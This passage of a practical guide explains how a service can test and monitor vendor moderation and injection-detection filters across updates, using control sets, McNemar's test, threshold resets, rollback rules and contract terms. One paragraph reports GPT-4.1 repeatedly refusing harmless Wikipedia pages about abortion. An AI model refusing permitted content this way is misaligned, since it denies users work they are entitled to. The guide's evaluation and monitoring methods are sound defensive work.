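These codes are not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, which is expected in early 2027 according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such detection to more kinds of harm. It is also considering telling certain services which technologies to use, instead of letting them assess the options. A platform told which technology to use would have less choice of filter, but it would still need its own measurements to set a threshold and decide how many reviewers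 to hire.

### Contract terms that affect a test

Before sending any messages, the service should read the vendor's terms for the exact product and trial. It needs permission to send harmful text in bulk, since an automated system may treat the test as abuse. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots that researchers used to test AutoMod. The service should also check whether it may publish its results or show them to a competing vendor. A restriction on either would weaken its negotiating position and keep other customers from learning about a fault.

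The vendor's terms on reusing submitted data affect the test as well as privacy. If the terms let the vendor train on the test messages, the filter's next version may do better on them than on new ones, as PIGuard did on the kind of text it had seen in training. The service can ask the vendor to exclude the test data from training and delete it after the trial. It should also keep the labels to itself and withhold some labelled messages throughout the trial.

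## Testing a filter again after each update

A test before purchase covers only one version of a filter. To notice when the vendor replaces that version, the service in the worked example can keep some of its labelled messages as a control set and resend them to the filter on a schedule. Suppose it keeps 5,000 messages, 500 harmful and 4,500 harmless, in the same mix of languages as its traffic.

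### Rescoring a control set

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used a control set of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They sent the same revision of each page to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week, so that later edits could not affect the scores. The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence. The researchers report that its behaviour stayed constant between public updates, although one of their tables lists 92 pages that it flagged on some dates but not on others. Since 2.4% is only about 75 pages, the 92 probably include pages on which OpenAI's older and current models differed.

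The researchers also used stored outputs to date the older model. They sent it texts whose results an earlier study had saved, got matching results, and concluded that it was still the version from July 2024. A customer's test set should include harmful texts as well as harmless ones. The researchers' set consists of Wikipedia pages, which are nearly all harmless, so it can reveal new false alarms but not a loss of recall.

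For each item, the service should store the raw score in every category, the flag, the date, the version it requested and any version name in the response. It should also record the region and the input format, since both can change the result.

A customer who compares only flags can miss a change in the scores. A threat whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.72 still gets flagged at a threshold of 0.7, but slightly milder threats may now pass. The service can compare all the scores using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between old and new scores when each set is sorted from lowest to highest and paired in that order. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the distance was 0.189 for Perspective's threat scores, 0.153 for severe toxicity and only 0.046 for flirtation, so a customer who had stored scores for only one category could have badly misjudged the update.

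This distance ignores which item got which score. If 50 threats fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and 50 jokes rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance would be zero. The service therefore also needs to compare each item's new score with its earlier one.

Some filters return slightly different scores for the same text, so the service should first score the set several times to learn the normal variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a study of language models rather than filters, reports a change only if a shift exceeds the recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also passes a fixed minimum. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints at seven providers. The providers Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details about suspected changes, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

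Repeated scoring matters most for text near a threshold. Dai and colleagues also monitored GPT-4.1 by asking it to repeat the same pages, and saw its refusals rise for pages about abortion. They then reran some pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused one unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs.

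Borderline items can give early warning that a filter has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for inputs on which a language model is almost evenly split between two outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. The method cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's output. A filter's customer could score 200 items near the threshold daily and the full set weekly. The customer should leave those 200 items out of any estimate of error rates, since their flags change far more often than those of ordinary messages.

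### Comparing the flags item by item

Suppose the filter newly flags 60 of the 5,000 items in the weekly run and newly clears 20. The number of flagged items rises from 520 to 560, which raises the flag rate by 0.8 percentage points. If these totals came from two separate random samples, a gap of this size or larger would occur by chance about one time in five.

But both versions scored the same items, so the service can use McNemar's test, which considers only the items whose verdict changed. If the update made the filter no more likely to flag messages overall, each changed item would be as likely to move one way as the other, like a coin flip. With b items newly flagged and c newly cleared, the test statistic is:

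(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 20 less than once in 100,000 times.

The test measures whether more verdicts changed in one direction than in the other, so it can miss changes that balance out. If the update had newly flagged 40 items and newly cleared 40, the statistic would be zero even though 80 verdicts had changed. To check whether the filter itself changed, the service should compare the total number of changed verdicts with the number that change between repeat runs of a single version.

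To find out whether the filter improved, the service checks the labels of the 80 changed items, preferably with reviewers who don't know which version flagged what:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Newly flagged | 15 | 45 |
| Newly cleared | 5 | 15 |
| Net change in flags | +10 | +30 |

Customers can compare two versions of a filter by rechecking the labels of only the items on which the versions disagree. When both versions give an item the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item adds equally to their errors whatever its label. However, rechecking only the disagreements distorts the estimates of each version's own error rates.

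The filter now catches 10 more of the 500 harmful items, which raises recall from 95% to 97%, but it also wrongly flags 30 more of the 4,500 harmless ones, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 1.7%. McNemar's test gives a chi-squared statistic of 5 for the harmful items and 15 for the harmless ones, so the evidence for the rise in false alarms is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in recall.

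The control set contains far more harm than real traffic does, so its ratio of three extra false alarms for each extra catch is too low for real use. On a million real messages, the update would catch about 100 more harmful ones and flag about 6,630 more harmless ones, or about 66 extra false alarms for each extra catch. The service chose its threshold of 0.7 on the basis that one miss does as much damage as 50 false alarms, and by that standard the update makes the filter slightly worse.

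The harmless items also need a breakdown by language:

| Language | Harmless items | Newly flagged | Newly cleared | Change in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,600 | 18 | 10 | +0.2 points |
| Spanish | 675 | 7 | 4 | +0.4 points |
| Arabic | 225 | 20 | 1 | +8.4 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the net increase falls on Arabic, which makes up 5% of the traffic. The English and Spanish changes could be due to chance. Because only 21 Arabic items changed, the service should calculate the coin-flip probability directly instead of using the formula. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 1 would occur by chance about once in 48,000 times. The service can use swap tests to make the same comparison for groups.

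### Running two versions side by side

If the vendor offers both versions at once, the service can send each live message to both, act only on the old version's result and log the new version's. It then reviews a sample of the messages that only the old version flagged and a sample of those that only the new version flagged.

Live traffic is better for measuring false alarms than recall. At the rates above, in half a month of messages, the new version would flag about 5,050 that the old version would not, and a random sample of 400 of those would include about six harmful ones. The 500 known harmful items in the control set give a better measure of recall.

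The method also can't show how users would react to the new version's decisions, and it may leave out some of the text from an agent's task. If the old detector stops a task at the third tool output, the new one never receives the fourth.

Microsoft's and Amazon's customers can't choose between an old model and its replacement, but they can save recent messages and their scores, then send the same messages again after a suspected update. This works only if they saved the scores before the update.

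### Resetting the threshold or rolling back

A higher threshold may remove the extra false alarms. To restore an FPR of 1%, the service ranks 6,100 freshly labelled harmless messages by their new scores and sets the threshold just below the 61st highest. It then checks recall at the new threshold. If the filter still catches at least 475 of the 500 harmful items, the update is no worse than the old version overall. If it catches only 450, the new version is worse at separating harmful messages from harmless ones. The service should confirm the result on messages that it did not use to choose the threshold.

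If the service has no labels, it could pick the threshold at which the new version flags as many messages as the old one did. This nearly restores the FPR, because most flags are false alarms, but it can hide a large loss of recall. If the filter still flagged 14,700 messages a month but its recall dropped from 95% to 75%, the FPR would rise only from 1% to 1.1%.

An overall threshold of 0.78 may still produce far more false alarms in Arabic than in English. The service would then need to set a separate threshold for Arabic, or keep using the old version for Arabic messages while it remains available. Filters that report only a few confidence levels offer fewer thresholds to choose from.

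Before it sees the results, the service should decide what would trigger a rollback, so that nobody adjusts the rule to fit them. For example, it might reset the threshold and then roll back if recall is more than two points lower or the FPR in any language is above 3%. A rollback is risky if the update closed a hole that attackers were using. The service can also roll back only while the vendor keeps the old version running, which at Google means until the retirement date. After that, the service can switch to another filter or have people review flagged messages before it removes them.

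### Why a control set ages

A filter can get worse on real traffic while its results on a control set stay the same. Suppose that after a year, 12% of harmful messages use slang that didn't exist when the service built the set, and the filter catches 40% of those but still 95% of the rest. Its recall is still 95% on the control set but about 88% on real traffic, so it misses 580 harmful messages a month instead of 250.

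The service therefore needs a fresh random sample of recent traffic as well, plus new harmful examples from reports and other searches. The two kinds of test together help to locate the cause of a change:

| Control set | Fresh samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores change | Error rates change | The vendor changed the filter |
| Scores stay the same | Error rates change | Users, attackers or input formats changed |
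| Scores change | Error rates stay the same | The update mainly affected texts that are now rare in traffic |

Labels also go out of date. If the service changes its policy on insults between friends, it has to relabel the affected items before comparing error rates, but it can still use the old scores.

The vendor may also train on the control set, as it might on messages from a trial. The risk is greater here because sending the same 5,000 messages every week gives a retraining loop like OpenAI's many chances to select them. The filter's scores on the control set would then rise without a matching improvement for users. To check for this, the service can hold back a reserve of labelled items and send it only after a major update. If the filter has improved much more on the control set than on the reserve, training on the control set is one possible reason.

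Replacing part of the test set each quarter keeps it closer to current language. During the changeover, the service should score the outgoing and incoming items with the same version of the filter. Otherwise, it could mistake a difference between the items for a change in the filter.

### Pinning or updating

Pinning makes results repeatable, which matters most to researchers and to companies that must explain past decisions. But in the slang example, it leads to 330 extra misses a month, equivalent to 16,500 false alarms if one miss counts as 50. The benefit of an update that caught the new slang as reliably as the old slang would be about ten times the net harm of the update tested above, even if the threshold stayed the same.

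An update can also make a filter worse at what it learned before. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites research on this effect, called "catastrophic forgetting", in models that adapt to new policies and attacks. An update that teaches a filter this year's slang could make it worse at detecting older insults, which is one reason to keep some old items in the control set.

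It is better to pin the current version, test each new version when it appears and switch to it once it passes than to pin one version indefinitely or follow an alias. It makes sense to pin injection detectors for shorter periods than moderation classifiers, because attackers search for text that a fixed detector misses. If an update stops an attack already under way, the service may reasonably install it first and test it afterwards.

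### Contract terms and published standards

Most of these tests depend on the vendor's cooperation, so a customer with bargaining power should write it into the contract:

| Term | What it should specify |
|---|---|
| Pinned versions | A version number that covers the model, thresholds and text processing, with a minimum lifetime |
| Notice | A fixed number of days before any change, and prompt notice of emergency fixes |
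| Changelog with error rates | Recall and FPR before and after each update on the same test set, by language |
| Overlap period | Enough time with both versions available to run them side by side |
| Test data | The right to run tests, and a ban on training with the test items |

The closest published template for the overlap period is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. It would require contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to offer a successor model alongside the current one for 30 days before replacing a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. If a change materially weakens safety guardrails or increases bias, contractors would have to report it within seven days of identifying it, which could be well after the change took effect.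 The government could run its own tests at any time and suspend use if the results were poor, and contractors could not train on its test data.

GSA revised the draft in June and took comments until 3 August, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). The revision covers systems based on large language models, so it might not cover an ordinary classifier. It also adds a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and a vendor might use that exception to withhold error rates.

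The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and the European standard EN 304 223, which ETSI based on it, require ("shall") organizations that deploy AI models to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. They only recommend ("should") that developers help these customers assess changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs. Both texts also recommend that customers be able to restore a "known good state" and monitor for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security. Because it concerns security, the monitoring advice applies more directly to injection detectors than to filters for insults.

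The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers come in two versions, one for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. Only the high-risk version requires disclosure of detailed performance metrics, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. Even with that version, the buyer must supply much of the detail. Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the article on accuracy leaves all the substance to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank.

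None of these texts specifically requires the vendor to report recall and false-positive rates with every update. A customer who wants those rates has to draft its own contract term, and a small customer on a vendor's standard terms will probably have to measure both rates itself.
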